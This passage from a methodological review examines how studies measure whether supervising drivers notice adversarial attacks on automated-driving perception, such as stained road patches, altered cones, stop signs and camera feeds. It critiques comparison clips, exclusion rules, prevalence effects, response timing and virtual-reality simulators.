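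Dashcam recordings work better for ordinary hazards. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, used clips, mostly from YouTube, of sudden braking, pedestrians, animals and other dangers. They chose video because near-collisions are too rare to study easily on the road and a simulator would not offer the same variety of hazards. They acknowledged that people watching a video may become passive viewers.

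Video also shows less detail than a driver sees through a windshield. Their clips were 1,280 pixels wide. If each frame covers 60 degrees of the view ahead, that is about 21 pixels per degree. A person with normal vision can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree, so a driver would see detail almost three times as fine. The difference matters most for a distant stain or sticker, which may be a blur on a screen until the car has nearly reached it. Low resolution should make an attack harder to notice in video than on the road, especially in the early seconds, when a driver has the most time to act. Screens also can't reproduce the brightness of direct sun, so sunlit stripes like those in the shadow study would probably stand out more on the road.

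Researchers also need to decide how much of the car's behavior to show. Kosovicheva and colleagues ended each hazard clip just before the driver who recorded it began to react. Otherwise, participants could have guessed from the braking or swerving that there was a hazard, without seeing it.

If a clip in an attack study ends before the car drifts, participants can judge only how the road looks, as in the shadow study. To measure how much seeing the drift helps, researchers could show one group a clip that stops before it and another group a clip that continues, then compare how many in each group notice the attack. Participants would still only see the drift, while a driver might also feel it through the seat. A clip test without physical motion is therefore likely to overstate how many drivers would miss the attack altogether, though some who would notice it on the road might do so too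 late to do anything.

### The road-patch survey and the people it excluded

Sato and colleagues used still frames to test whether drivers would distrust the dirty road patch used in their attack. They recruited 100 people with driving experience through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 79 of them had used automated lane centering. Participants imagined that the car was steering itself along a local road, then saw the view from the driver's seat at 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would leave its lane. The last frame showed the moment just before the attack would begin to affect the steering. For each frame, participants said whether they would take over to avoid danger.

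The dirty patch had three versions, with stains ranging from faint to dense and prominent. For comparison, participants also judged a plain patch with no stains.

More people chose to take over as the patch got closer, but even for the most visible version, fewer than 25% did so before the attack took effect. Fewer than 20% did so at least 2.5 seconds beforehand, when an average driver would still have had time to prevent the lane departure. For the two fainter versions, that figure was below 15%, about the same as for the plain patch.

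The plain patch makes these figures much more informative because it shows that some people would take over for any large patch on the road. Hardly more people took over for the fainter stains than for the plain patch.

They expect take-overs to be even rarer in practice. On a highway, the patch would be farther away at the same moment and harder to see, and a computer-generated patch may look less natural than a real one. The survey format probably also encouraged take-overs, because being asked about danger five times in a row would make most people look for it.

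But participants who said they would take over may not have done so in a real car, and the survey could have overstated or understated how many drivers would act. Participants who would have gripped the wheel and waited could only answer yes or no. If many of them answered no, the survey understated how many drivers would have been ready to correct the car.

Before showing any patches, Sato and colleagues asked the same questions about the unaltered road and accepted only people who said they would not take over there. They reasoned that the attack affects drivers who are willing to use lane centering, and that someone who would take over on an ordinary road is unlikely to leave it on. They also used the rule to help remove people who were answering at random.

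These are sensible reasons, but the rule also removed the most cautious people, who were probably the most likely to take over at the patch. Suppose 130 people had applied, and 30 of them would have taken over on the unaltered road. At the patch, 27 of those 30 would have taken over, as would 25 of the other 100. Without the rule, the take-over rate at the patch would be 52 out of 130, or 40%. With the rule, which excludes the 30, the rate is 25 out of 100, or 25%.

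The rule also guarantees that nobody in the final group took over on the unaltered road, which makes that road useless as a comparison. In the example, the patch seems to raise take-overs from 0% to 25% in the final group, but it raises them from 23% to 40% in the full group of 130. The exclusions therefore lower the take-over rate with the patch, which makes the attack look better hidden, but they exaggerate the increase over the unaltered road, which makes it look easier to notice.

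The figure of less than 25% describes only people who were already comfortable letting the car steer on that road. Sato and colleagues do not say how many people they turned away, so readers can't work out the rate for drivers in general. This largely doesn't affect the comparison between the dirty patch and the plain one, because the same people judged both.

### Videos on the screen of a parked car

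A driver can see the road patch through the windshield. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes the live camera picture instead. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the attack makes the car misjudge that distance and accelerate. The road looks normal, so a driver could see the alteration only on a screen in the car that shows the camera picture.

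Zhou and colleagues had 30 people sit in the driver's seat of a parked car equipped with openpilot and watch prerecorded highway videos on its screen. After each video, they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. They then answered the same questions about a still frame from the video, enlarged to show more detail.

More than 75% of participants noticed the crudest alteration, in both the video and the still. With the two best-hidden versions, nobody chose to take over after watching the video, but some participants (fewer than 20%) did after seeing the still.

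Participants were therefore more likely to respond to the same alteration in a still than in the video. The enlargement could explain much of this, and so could the order, since everyone watched the video first. But people can also study a still for longer than they can study a single moment of a drive. A survey that uses stills probably overestimates how often drivers would notice small visual details.

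Zhou and colleagues also showed participants a still image of an earlier attack that used a pattern on the back of a truck. This time, 24 of the 30 participants (80%) said they would take over. Zhou and colleagues concluded that physical patterns are too easy to notice.

It is fairer to compare the 80% for the truck pattern with the figure of less than 20% for stills of Zhou and colleagues' own attack than with the 0%, because the 0% comes from videos and they tested the truck pattern only as a still. That gap is still large. With only 30 participants, however, the true rate for the truck pattern could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. They also tested only one image of one pattern, so the result is weak evidence about physical attacks in general, some of which look very different, such as a road patch that resembles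 a repair.

The paper describes no unaltered videos. The 0% results partly make up for this, since they show that participants didn't object to everything. But there was no such check for the truck. If a truck with a large, garish advertisement on its back had prompted 40% of participants to take over, the 80% would look less impressive.

Zhou and colleagues report that 99% of participants prefer to look at the screen while driving, but that percentage isn't possible with 30 participants. Twenty-nine people would be 97%, and 30 would be 100%. The researchers may have added up rounded figures, since three groups of 10 would each round to 33%, for a total of 99%.

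The mistake is harmless, but how often drivers look at the screen matters a lot, because it is the only place they can notice this attack before the car accelerates. A third of participants said they would look at the screen for most of the drive, which would leave little time to watch the road. People told to watch a screen in a parked car will pay it more attention than most drivers can, so the study probably overstates how many drivers would notice an alteration on the screen.

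### Does the object look innocent?

Two other surveys tested whether an altered object would pass for a normal one. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of a traffic cone so that self-driving software failed to detect it even with both a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with lasers.

The researchers inserted computer-generated red cones into two real driving photographs, at a near and a far position in each. One cone was normal, one had the altered shape, and two were broken but could still be detected by the software. The researchers asked 105 people with driving experience whether each object was a valid traffic cone and which cone had the most unusual shape.

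About 60% of participants accepted the altered cone as valid, roughly the same as for the normal cone. Fewer accepted the broken cones. When participants picked the most unusual shape, they chose the altered cone least often.

Cao and colleagues found that about 40% of people rejected the altered cone, and about 40% also rejected the normal one. Without the normal cone, they might have concluded that 40% of people had noticed something wrong with the altered one. They suggest that the normal cone's color and shading did not match the photographs, which would mean that people were reacting to the editing. The same reaction could occur in any study with edited footage. It could also hide a real difference between the cones, because someone who has already decided that a cone looks pasted in may not examine its shape.

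A supervising driver who sees an ordinary cone in the lane will try to avoid it, so an innocent appearance would not protect this attack. The cone would have to look like empty road to escape notice. The survey by Cao and colleagues therefore can't show whether the attack would succeed against partial automation. This is not a flaw in their work, because they were studying highly automated cars that don't rely on a supervising driver. Looking innocent matters much more for a stained road patch, because a driver who believes it is a repair will let the car drive over it.

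The sign survey in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* covered patterns that make a car detect a road sign where there isn't one. People must neither mistake these patterns for real signs nor find them strange.

Of the 121 participants, 90% said a picture of a genuine sign contained a real sign, but only 21% said so about the new pattern, so it met the first condition fairly well. It did less well on the second, since only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. The researchers consider 41% a success because three earlier kinds of pattern scored between 12% and 18%. A fourth scored 63%, but it included the word "STOP", and most people took it for a real sign.

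The 41% is hard to judge because the researchers published no daily-life rating for an ordinary picture, and the cone survey shows that even a normal object can score far below 100%. The new patterns are supposed to resemble advertisements and street art, so real advertisements and murals would have been the obvious comparison. If those had scored 45%, the new pattern would be well disguised, but if they had scored 90%, about half of the participants would have found something odd about it.

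### What a comparison clip should match

A comparison clip should differ from the attack clip only in the attack. The simplest way is to use the same drive with and without the attack, which researchers can do with simulated or edited video. With dashcam recordings, they can only approximate this. Kosovicheva and colleagues did so by taking their comparison clips from the same recordings as the hazards, at least 10 seconds before the hazard appeared whenever possible, so the road, weather and camera were usually the same.

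Speed needs to match because an unusually slow or fast car can itself make people respond, which may have happened in the shadow study. Weather needs to match because it changes how visible the attack is and how many harmless oddities, such as reflections on a wet road, people might react to.

The attack and comparison clips should be the same length, because participants are more likely to press the key for no good reason during a longer clip. If a participant does this once every five minutes on average, the chance of at least one such press is about 3% in a 10-second clip and 18% in a one-minute clip. Longer attack clips would therefore make people seem to detect attacks that they never noticed. Researchers should also count responses over the same part of the drive in both clips. If they count only presses within a five-second response window in the attack clip, but any press in the comparison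 clip, the attack will look harder to detect than it is.

Researchers also need a comparison clip with a harmless oddity of about the same size as the attack. The plain patch served this purpose in the road-patch survey, and the broken cones did in the cone survey. Suppose 30% of people respond to a misleading patch, 28% to an ordinary repair and 5% to a clean road. In that case, people clearly see the patch but treat it almost as they would a repair.

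An ordinary repair is the right comparison for testing whether the attack passes for normal road wear, and the attack does very well by that measure. If the claim is about danger, it doesn't matter that the 30% who responded to the attack might also have responded to a repair, because they would have been ready for the drift either way.

Participants shouldn't see both versions of the same scene, because the difference between them would reveal what the study is about. Researchers can avoid this by splitting participants into two groups, where one sees the attack on road A and a clean version of road B, and the other sees the reverse. Everyone then sees an attack and a comparison clip, and each road appears in both forms across the two groups.

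Two roads are still too few to tell whether a result is due to the attack or to something about the road, such as how worn it already looks. Sato and colleagues tested the lane-centering software on 40 recorded drives but used only one in their survey, and the shadow study also used a single road. By contrast, Kosovicheva and colleagues could draw on 436 different clips with hazards and 925 without.

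They also had a better way to remove careless participants than excluding anyone who would take over on a clean road, since that rule can also remove people who are simply cautious. They mixed 40 clips of everyday scenes in with the driving clips and asked whether each was indoors or outdoors. Anyone who got less than 85% of these right would have been excluded, but nobody did, and the average score was 98.4%.

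### How often something is wrong

Prevalence is the share of trials, or of driving time, in which an anomaly appears. It is very high in the published attack studies, although most drivers will probably never encounter a perception attack. Two of the four clips in the shadow study contained the attack, as did three of the four patches in the road-patch survey. All five videos in the cruise-control study contained an alteration.

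Kosovicheva and colleagues tested how the rarity of hazards changes what people report. Each participant watched hundreds of dashcam clips, each a third of a second long, and said after each one whether it contained a hazard that would require a response. In the main experiment, participants learned after every clip whether they had been right. The same people completed one session in which half of the clips contained a hazard and another in which only 4% did. Further experiments varied the feedback or made the hazards even rarer.

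| Experiment | Missed when hazards were more common | Missed when hazards were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18.2% (hazards in 50% of clips) | 39.7% (hazards in 4%) |
| Same, with a chance to correct each answer | 18.0% (50%) | 34.1% (4%) |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16.1% (50%) | 25.6% (4%) |
| No feedback after clips | 23.6% (50%) | 26.6% (4%) |
| Feedback after every clip, very rare hazards | 36.6% (10%) | 56.9% (1%) |

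In the main experiment, people missed more than twice as many hazards when hazards were rare, and their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. They had apparently become less ready to report a hazard, while their ability to tell a hazard from an ordinary scene had barely changed. Before the experiment with very rare hazards, the researchers told half of the participants that people often miss rare events and asked them to watch for such events, but this made no significant difference.

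Feedback mattered a lot. Without it, the difference between 23.6% and 26.6% was small enough to be chance. People who never learn whether they were right may not realize how rare the hazards are. Attack studies rarely give participants this feedback, so making the attack rarer in a short online test might change the result very little.

On the road, however, drivers do get some feedback, because a driver who brakes for a shadow soon learns that braking was unnecessary. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that many such experiences could make drivers less likely to respond to a real hazard. If they are right, drivers will detect more attacks in a short test where half of the clips contain one than they would on the road.

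A later analysis of the same data makes this more worrying for attacks that look harmless. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) combined the answers with 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. Participants missed fewer of the dangerous-looking hazards overall. But with feedback after every clip, they missed even the quarter rated most dangerous at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

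In the main experiment, rarity raised the miss rate by 12 percentage points for the most dangerous quarter of hazards and by 32 points for the least dangerous quarter. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so rarity may not raise the miss rate more for mild hazards. But mild hazards were easier to miss, and a stain that passes for a road repair would look milder than almost anything in the clips. Song and Wolfe also found a small effect of rarity in the experiment without feedback, where the original analysis had found none.

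These experiments used extremely short clips, and people might depend less on their expectations if they had several seconds to look. But rarity also affects drivers. Beanland, Lenné and Underwood (2014), in *Safety in numbers*, asked people in a driving simulator to report every bus and motorcycle they saw. People were slower to detect each type of vehicle when it was rare and the other was common.

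People may also respond more slowly to road hazards when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning sound as a hazard began took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond when every clip contained a hazard, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. The two figures come from experiments that also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But even part of that delay would be serious in an attack that moves the car out of its lane in under a second.

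If attacks were rarer, a cautious estimate is that some of the few people who responded would no longer do so. Simply doubling the attack studies' missed-detection rates would be wrong, because the shadow study's rate is already 80% and people would also raise fewer false alarms.

Making attacks realistically rare makes sessions long. If 1% of clips contain an attack and each clip lasts 10 seconds, a participant has to watch for 83 minutes to see five attacks, and each miss changes that person's detection rate by 20 percentage points. It may be better to show each participant one attack during a longer ordinary drive and recruit more people. With 200 participants, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points.

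### Long drives and divided attention

A longer drive would also show what happens when supervising becomes tedious. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, even though the car was driving.

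According to ScienceBlog's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) describes a follow-up with 60 drivers, whose accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first 10 minutes, their accuracy was about 88% at best.

Most clip tests end before this decline could begin. For example, the simulated drives that Zhang and colleagues showed their participants lasted about 11 seconds. Participants in a short test will therefore tend to detect more attacks than they would late in a long drive. The size of the difference is uncertain, since drivers on real roads can take breaks and some cars remind them to watch the road. Researchers could measure it by showing the attack to some participants in the first few minutes of a drive and to others after half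 an hour. If they showed it to everyone at the end, they could not separate the effect of tiredness from the effect of the attack.

Alert people can also miss something obvious because they are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count how often a team passed a basketball. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game.

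A supervising driver watching a truck merge could miss a stained patch in the same way, even while looking at the road. Many of the drivers in the Volvo test-track study, by contrast, saw the obstacle but trusted the car to deal with it. A driver who trusts the car too much needs to know what it can't do, while one who never noticed the patch might need an alert.

Participants in the shadow study saw an empty road and were told to respond if anything seemed wrong, so inattentional blindness was unlikely. A driver with other things to watch would probably miss the stripes more often, so the published clip tests likely overstate detection for this reason too.

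To include this effect, researchers could ask participants to do what a supervising driver normally does, such as watch the traffic and respond to hazards, without mentioning the road surface. Shortly after the car passed the attack, they could stop the video and ask what had been on the road. They could ask each person only once, because the question would tell participants what to look for next time. They would also need to record any steering or braking before the question, since a driver who saw the patch, judged it harmless and forgot it would give the same answer as one who never saw it.

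## Recording the response and its timing

In an attack as fast as the one by Sato and colleagues, the number of detections can depend on which action the researchers record and when they start timing.

### What each instrument records

A person who spots a misleading patch looks at it, forms an opinion about it and may then move a hand or foot, and no single instrument records all three.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
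|---|---|---|
| Key press | When a participant decides to report something | What they responded to, and whether they would have steered or braked |
| Mouse click | The same decision, plus a place on the screen | How much of the delay came from moving the pointer |
| Pedal or steering wheel | When, how hard and in which direction a person acts | Anyone who notices the attack but waits |
| Headset controller | Simulated steering, braking and take-overs | The time it takes to reach a real pedal or wheel |
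| Eye tracker | Where the eyes point and for how long | Whether the person registered or distrusted what was there |
| Questions afterwards | What people remember and how they explain it | When they noticed, and whatever they have forgotten |

Recording key presses costs little and works in any web browser, which helps explain the method's popularity. Its main weakness is that a participant may press the key during an attack for an unrelated reason. In *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, written for Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) describe this as a common criticism of tests that measure reaction time. They add that people who are more sensitive to risk may respond differently even if they see the same things.

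Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by having participants click on whatever worries them. A click on the patch is much better evidence that the participant noticed it than a press of the space bar, but it comes later because the participant has to move the pointer first.

### A space bar, an eye tracker and a test of memory

In *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) used several of these instruments in one experiment. They tested 40 people and kept the results of 32, of whom 29 were men and all were in their twenties. Some of the excluded participants had misunderstood the task, for example by confusing "take over" with "overtake".

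Participants watched 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane highway and imagined they were in an automated car. Some of the clips of up to 9 seconds contained a hazard, a car ahead that braked from the first frame and stood still in the lane during the final second.

In the first part of the experiment, participants watched each clip to the end. They then chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or do nothing, and placed the surrounding cars on an overhead view of the road. In the second part, they watched half of the clips again and could press the space bar to stop a clip as soon as they had decided how to take over.

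With clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75% to 80% of the time when there was one. The hazard clips were harder because participants also had to pick the right maneuver. With one-second clips, they chose poorly in both cases. The eye tracker showed that the hazard held their gaze. At the end of the one-second hazard clips, 10% were looking in the rear-view mirror, compared with 48% when there was no hazard.

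Participants' answers in the memory test often didn't match their decisions. In some clips, a car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free. Participants correctly chose to steer right in 90 of these trials, but in 31% of those they then failed to place a car nearby on the left. Some may have steered right out of habit. Others may have used information that they couldn't report a few seconds later, and a study that relied on questions afterwards would have counted them as unaware.

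Participants had seen every clip before the space-bar task, so they may have remembered which ones ended badly. Lu and colleagues also analyzed whether people pressed the bar, not how soon, so the experiment doesn't provide reaction times to the hazards.

People can apparently detect many hazards from less video than the one-second clips provide. In the main dashcam experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, a third of a second was enough for participants to catch about 82% of the hazards when half of the clips contained one. Those participants only had to say whether there was a hazard. Working out what to do apparently takes longer, and Lu and colleagues' participants had to choose a maneuver that depended on the cars around them.

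### Delays in keyboards, browsers and screens

A computer logs a key press slightly after it happens. Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices*, measured this delay with a robotic finger that pressed the space bar a known time after a white square appeared on the screen. They tested two desktop computers and two laptops with four common programs for running online experiments.

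The programs logged the presses 71 to 87 milliseconds late on average, and the delay also depended on the browser and computer. One program, jsPsych, was about 70 milliseconds late in Chrome on a desktop and about 120 milliseconds late in Edge on a laptop.

Other measurements are similar or somewhat lower. *The timing mega-study* (Bridges, Pitiot and colleagues, 2020) cites another team's robotic tests, which found delays of 50 to 70 milliseconds in most set-ups and 133 milliseconds in one. It also notes that Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues used an outdated version of one of the programs. A later test of a Dutch platform for language experiments, *IDLaS-NL* (2023), found errors broadly comparable to those of Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues. The keyboard alone accounts for part of the delay. *Conducting perception research over the internet* (2015) gives averages of 18 to 34 milliseconds for four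 PC keyboards and 20 to 40 milliseconds for keyboards on Macs.

Screens add a smaller error. In Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues' tests, images stayed on screen for an average of 6 milliseconds too short to 26 milliseconds too long, depending on the program. Those were still images, and a video can also stall or skip frames. Researchers can spot a stall by logging both the position in the video and the computer's clock at every press. The frame rate also limits precision. Lu and colleagues' clips ran at 20 frames per second, so each frame lasted 50 milliseconds.

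A car covers about 1.1 meters in 80 milliseconds at 30 mph, and 2.5 meters at 70 mph. A constant delay of that size affects attack clips and comparison clips equally when they are shown on the same equipment, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them. But it can turn a press made just before a deadline into a miss. If a participant pressed 50 milliseconds before the response window closed, the computer would log the press after it closed. In a laboratory, researchers can measure the delay and subtract it. In an online study, where participants use different computers, they can at least report how many presses came within about a tenth of a second of the deadline.

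The eye tracker that Lu and colleagues used took 2,000 samples per second, or one every half a millisecond. But the tracker and the software may also take time to process each sample, which adds to the timing error. Researchers who use pedals, wheels or headset controllers should measure the whole delay, as Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues did for keyboards. With pedals and wheels, they also have to decide which action counts as the start of a response, because a driver may ease off the accelerator before braking or tighten their grip before steering.

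### When to start the clock

A reaction time also needs a starting point. Suppose a clip shows a car approaching a stained patch. The patch enters the picture at 3 seconds as a few gray pixels near the horizon. At 6.5 seconds, it is large enough for most people to see the stains. The car begins to drift left at 9 seconds, and a participant presses the key at 9.4 seconds.

| The clock starts when | Time in the clip | Reaction time |
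|---|---|---|
| The patch enters the picture | 3.0 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| The patch becomes discernible | 6.5 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| The car begins to drift | 9.0 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The same press looks very slow or very fast depending on where the timing starts. Measured from the start of the drift, this one took 0.4 seconds. The drift would still be tiny by then, and keyboard delay could account for a fifth of that time, so the participant may have been responding to the patch. Another participant who pressed at 8.8 seconds would have a reaction time of minus 0.2 seconds from the start of the drift, and could not have been responding to it.

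The frame where the patch first appears is easy to find, but response times measured from that frame include several seconds when nobody could have recognized the patch. The start of the drift is just as easy to find in a simulator's records. Timing from that point is the right choice for studying how quickly people correct a drift, but it leaves out any earlier chance to notice the patch.

To measure the time budget, researchers should start the clock when the patch becomes discernible. That moment depends on the screen, the light and people's eyesight, so they have to measure it. They could show a separate group versions of the clip that stop at different points, ask whether anything looks unusual, and use the point at which half of the group says yes. If they also publish the raw press times and all three possible starting points, others can recalculate the results.

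People who never press have no reaction time, so an average of the recorded times describes only those who responded.

### Surprise and deliberate waiting

Even a carefully measured starting point for response time may be wrong for some participants. Engström, Liu and colleagues argue in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* that when a person responds depends on what they expected. In their account, drivers constantly predict what will happen next, revise those predictions as they see more, and act once enough evidence against their expectations has built up. Response time should therefore be measured from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected.

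For example, a driver approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake, so it makes little sense to measure reaction time from the moment its brake lights come on. On an open freeway, the same brake lights could be the first sign of danger.

Engström and colleagues tested the idea on 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. In all of them, the driver was watching the road. Analysts marked the first surprising evidence in each event, and the moment when it was clear that the driver was closing in on the car ahead. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. The best-fitting line, in seconds, was:

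response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds if the danger is clear at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes 2 seconds to become clear. An older rule of thumb gives 1.25 seconds for every such event, which is too long for sudden events and too short for gradual ones. The fit is fairly loose, with a correlation of 0.55, but published experiments also show that response times depend on the situation. In four simulator studies that Engström and colleagues examined, the average response time ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds.

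In the invented clip, a participant who takes the patch for a repair has no reason to be surprised until the car drifts at 9 seconds, so their response time is measured from then. A participant who distrusts patched roads may be surprised at 6.5 seconds. The person who pressed at 9.4 seconds could be either, and we can't tell which from the press alone. A drift that starts gently would probably also produce slower responses than a sudden swerve, because the evidence builds up more slowly.

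The formula itself shouldn't be applied to supervising drivers, because it is based on people who were driving manually and responding to the car ahead. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) offers ways to calculate surprise from mathematical models of what drivers expect, but these focus on external events such as another road user's behavior, so a drift by the driver's own car would need a different model.

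The surprise-based method also relies on judgment. When two analysts' marked times differed by 300 milliseconds or more, they discussed the difference until they agreed. Even careful analysts can therefore disagree about the starting point by several times a keyboard's delay.

A late response can also be deliberate. Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, studied what drivers do when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. When the car crossed 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers began to brake about 1.5 seconds after the crossing on average. When it crossed about 3.5 seconds before impact, they waited about 2.2 seconds. Waiting could be sensible, since later responses were associated with avoiding a crash when the other driver returned to the correct lane.

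A supervising driver might notice an adversarial patch but wait to see what the car does. To separate waiting from late noticing, researchers could give participants one key for "I have noticed something" and another for "I would take over now". But a key for noticing things encourages participants to look for them.

### Response windows and the hazard perception test

A response window avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers only need to decide which presses count. Driver-licensing authorities have long experience with response windows. Since November 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to watch clips filmed from a driver's perspective and press a button as soon as they see a developing hazard. A developing hazard is an event, such as a vehicle emerging from a side road, that will eventually require the camera car to slow down or steer.

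In *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) scored people by how much of the hazard's development time remained when they pressed. If a hazard develops over 5 seconds, a press after 1 second leaves 80% of that time and scores much higher than a press after 4 seconds, which leaves 20%. They tested 16 computer-generated clips from the official materials. The 105 experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100, and the 73 learners averaged 48.3.

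Two of the clips did not show the expected difference, even though they came from the official test. Researchers who use only one or two attack clips in a study cannot tell whether they have picked a similarly odd one.

Scores on such tests are also related to crashes. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, studied new drivers in Queensland, Australia. In the year after the test, those who failed were 25% more likely to crash while driving (plausible range 6% to 48%), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. According to SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training and driving test?*, they had this higher risk despite an extra year of restrictions, such as a ban on driving in the dark. Raftery and Wundersitz report that drivers who pass on the first attempt have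 fewer crashes than those who need at least three, although they consider the overall evidence limited.

These results are good evidence that timed key presses can compare drivers, but weaker evidence that a clip test can estimate how many drivers would miss an attack. A test can rank drivers correctly even if they all detect far more hazards on a screen than on the road. The licensing tests also use ordinary hazards and concern people who do the driving themselves.

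In the invented clip, the response window could open at 6.5 seconds, when most people can see the stains, and close at 9.8 seconds, just before the car leaves its lane. A participant who presses at 5 seconds might have very good eyesight or might be reacting to something else. Discarding the press could count someone who noticed early as a miss, because they may see no reason to press again. Researchers can ask the participant why they pressed, and check how many people press during the same stretch of the comparison clip. If 6% press before 6.5 seconds in both versions, the early presses probably have little to do with the patch.

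Someone who presses every 3 seconds will always hit a 3.3-second window, even if they never notice the attack. Raftery and Wundersitz cite the principle that a hazard test should identify inappropriate responses and people who are trying to cheat. An attack study could set a maximum number of presses per clip before collecting data, then publish the results with and without the people who exceeded it, since some of them may be nervous rather than careless.

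The shadow study used one key to mark both the start and the end of a problem. This is also risky, because one accidental press would reverse the meaning of every later press. Using two different keys would be safer, as would having participants hold a key down for as long as something seems wrong.

Researchers can also stop the clip and ask what will happen next. Raftery and Wundersitz say this prediction test may be a more robust measure of hazard perception, because the answer shows what the person understood. Austroads' *Understanding hazard perception key to improving novice driver safety* describes both kinds of test as valid. In an attack study, if the clip stops just before the patch and a participant predicts that the car will drift left, the participant has understood the danger. But the researchers choose when to stop the clip, so they don't learn when the participant would have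 acted.

### Avara: stop signs in a virtual-reality headset

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*Avara*, 2024) built a virtual-reality system to test how drivers respond to altered stop signs. It costs less than $2,000, while the professional driving simulator they compare it with costs at least $250,000. Participants wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker and used hand controllers to steer, brake or take over from an automated car. The system recorded their gaze and actions 90 times per second, about every 11 milliseconds.

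The car drove at 30 mph along empty suburban roads and reached three intersections. Every participant saw an ordinary stop sign, then a dirty one, then one altered to mislead a car. The car stopped at the first two signs but drove past the third.

Ma and colleagues used three main measures: whether participants took over before the altered sign, the average time their eyes rested on one point, and their ratings afterwards of how abnormal each sign looked, from 1 to 5.

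The average rating rose from 2.28 for the dirty sign to 3.60 for the altered one, and the gaze measure rose from 0.16 to 0.37. Ma and colleagues interpret this as greater awareness of the altered sign. But the car also failed to stop at the altered sign, which gave participants a reason to stare at it and brake regardless of how it looked. Participants could also watch a recording of their drive while they answered the questions, so some may have noticed the alteration only then.

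The fixed order adds to the problem. In a pilot, the altered sign came second, and participants were surprised when the car ignored it and became more cautious at the next intersection. Ma and colleagues therefore moved the altered sign to the end, which kept this caution from affecting responses to the dirty sign but gave everyone more practice before they saw the altered one. Showing each person only one kind of sign would have avoided both effects, but it would have required more participants.

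The timing of the take-overs could partly show whether participants were responding to the sign or to the car. By default, the simulated car brakes at 10 meters per second squared, so it needs about 9 meters to stop from 30 mph. If it normally stopped right at the sign, a participant could not tell that it had failed to brake until about 0.7 seconds before reaching the altered sign. An earlier take-over must have had another cause, such as the look of the sign or general caution, though someone used to gentler braking might have become nervous sooner. Ma and colleagues collected the data needed for this comparison, but their published take-over rates don't include it.

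After the first drive, Ma and colleagues explained the attacks to participants, showed them examples and had them drive again. The number who took over at the altered sign rose from 37 (42%) to 57 (64%). They attribute the rise to this education, but no group repeated the drive without it. By the second drive, participants had also seen the car ignore a stop sign at the third intersection and had answered questions about whether the signs looked unusual and whether the car had behaved weirdly. Either experience could have made them more likely to take over.

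Even so, more than a third did not take over on the second drive. Some may have thought the new altered sign looked normal, as one participant said of a faint shadow. Others may not have bothered because there was nothing on the road to hit.

The paper gives different numbers of participants. The introduction mentions 60, the description of recruitment 89, and the results 91 in the first drive, of whom 89 returned for the second. One usability question has 86 answers. The take-over results are probably based on 89 participants, since the 42% and 64% both fit that total.

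The take-over rates for individual attacks are harder to explain because all four are above the overall 42% for the first drive. They are 81% for signs with a dark shadow and 70%, 58% and 52% for three other kinds of alteration. These rates may combine both drives or leave out some participants, but as published they are a weak basis for ranking the attacks.

Ma and colleagues removed some responses as outliers. One participant took over at every intersection and explained that they could never fully trust an automated car. Others gave survey answers that didn't match their driving or gaze. Removing equipment errors is reasonable, but removing people because their measures disagree makes the remaining measures look more consistent than they are. The participant who took over at every intersection was also behaving as a very cautious supervising driver might.

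Finally, participants watched the same driving scene as an online video, which could have shown whether people notice more in a headset than on an ordinary screen. Ma and colleagues asked them how well they noticed the stop sign in the video and how different each sign looked, but published only participants' opinions of the system. Nearly half found the video unrealistic, while 76% thought the headset represented real driving accurately. Of 86 participants, 54 would recommend the headset for driver training and 39 would recommend the video. The study therefore supports the headset as more realistic, but not as a better measure of noticing. Everyone also watched the video last, after two drives and a lesson about attacks, so even the unpublished answers would be hard to compare fairly.

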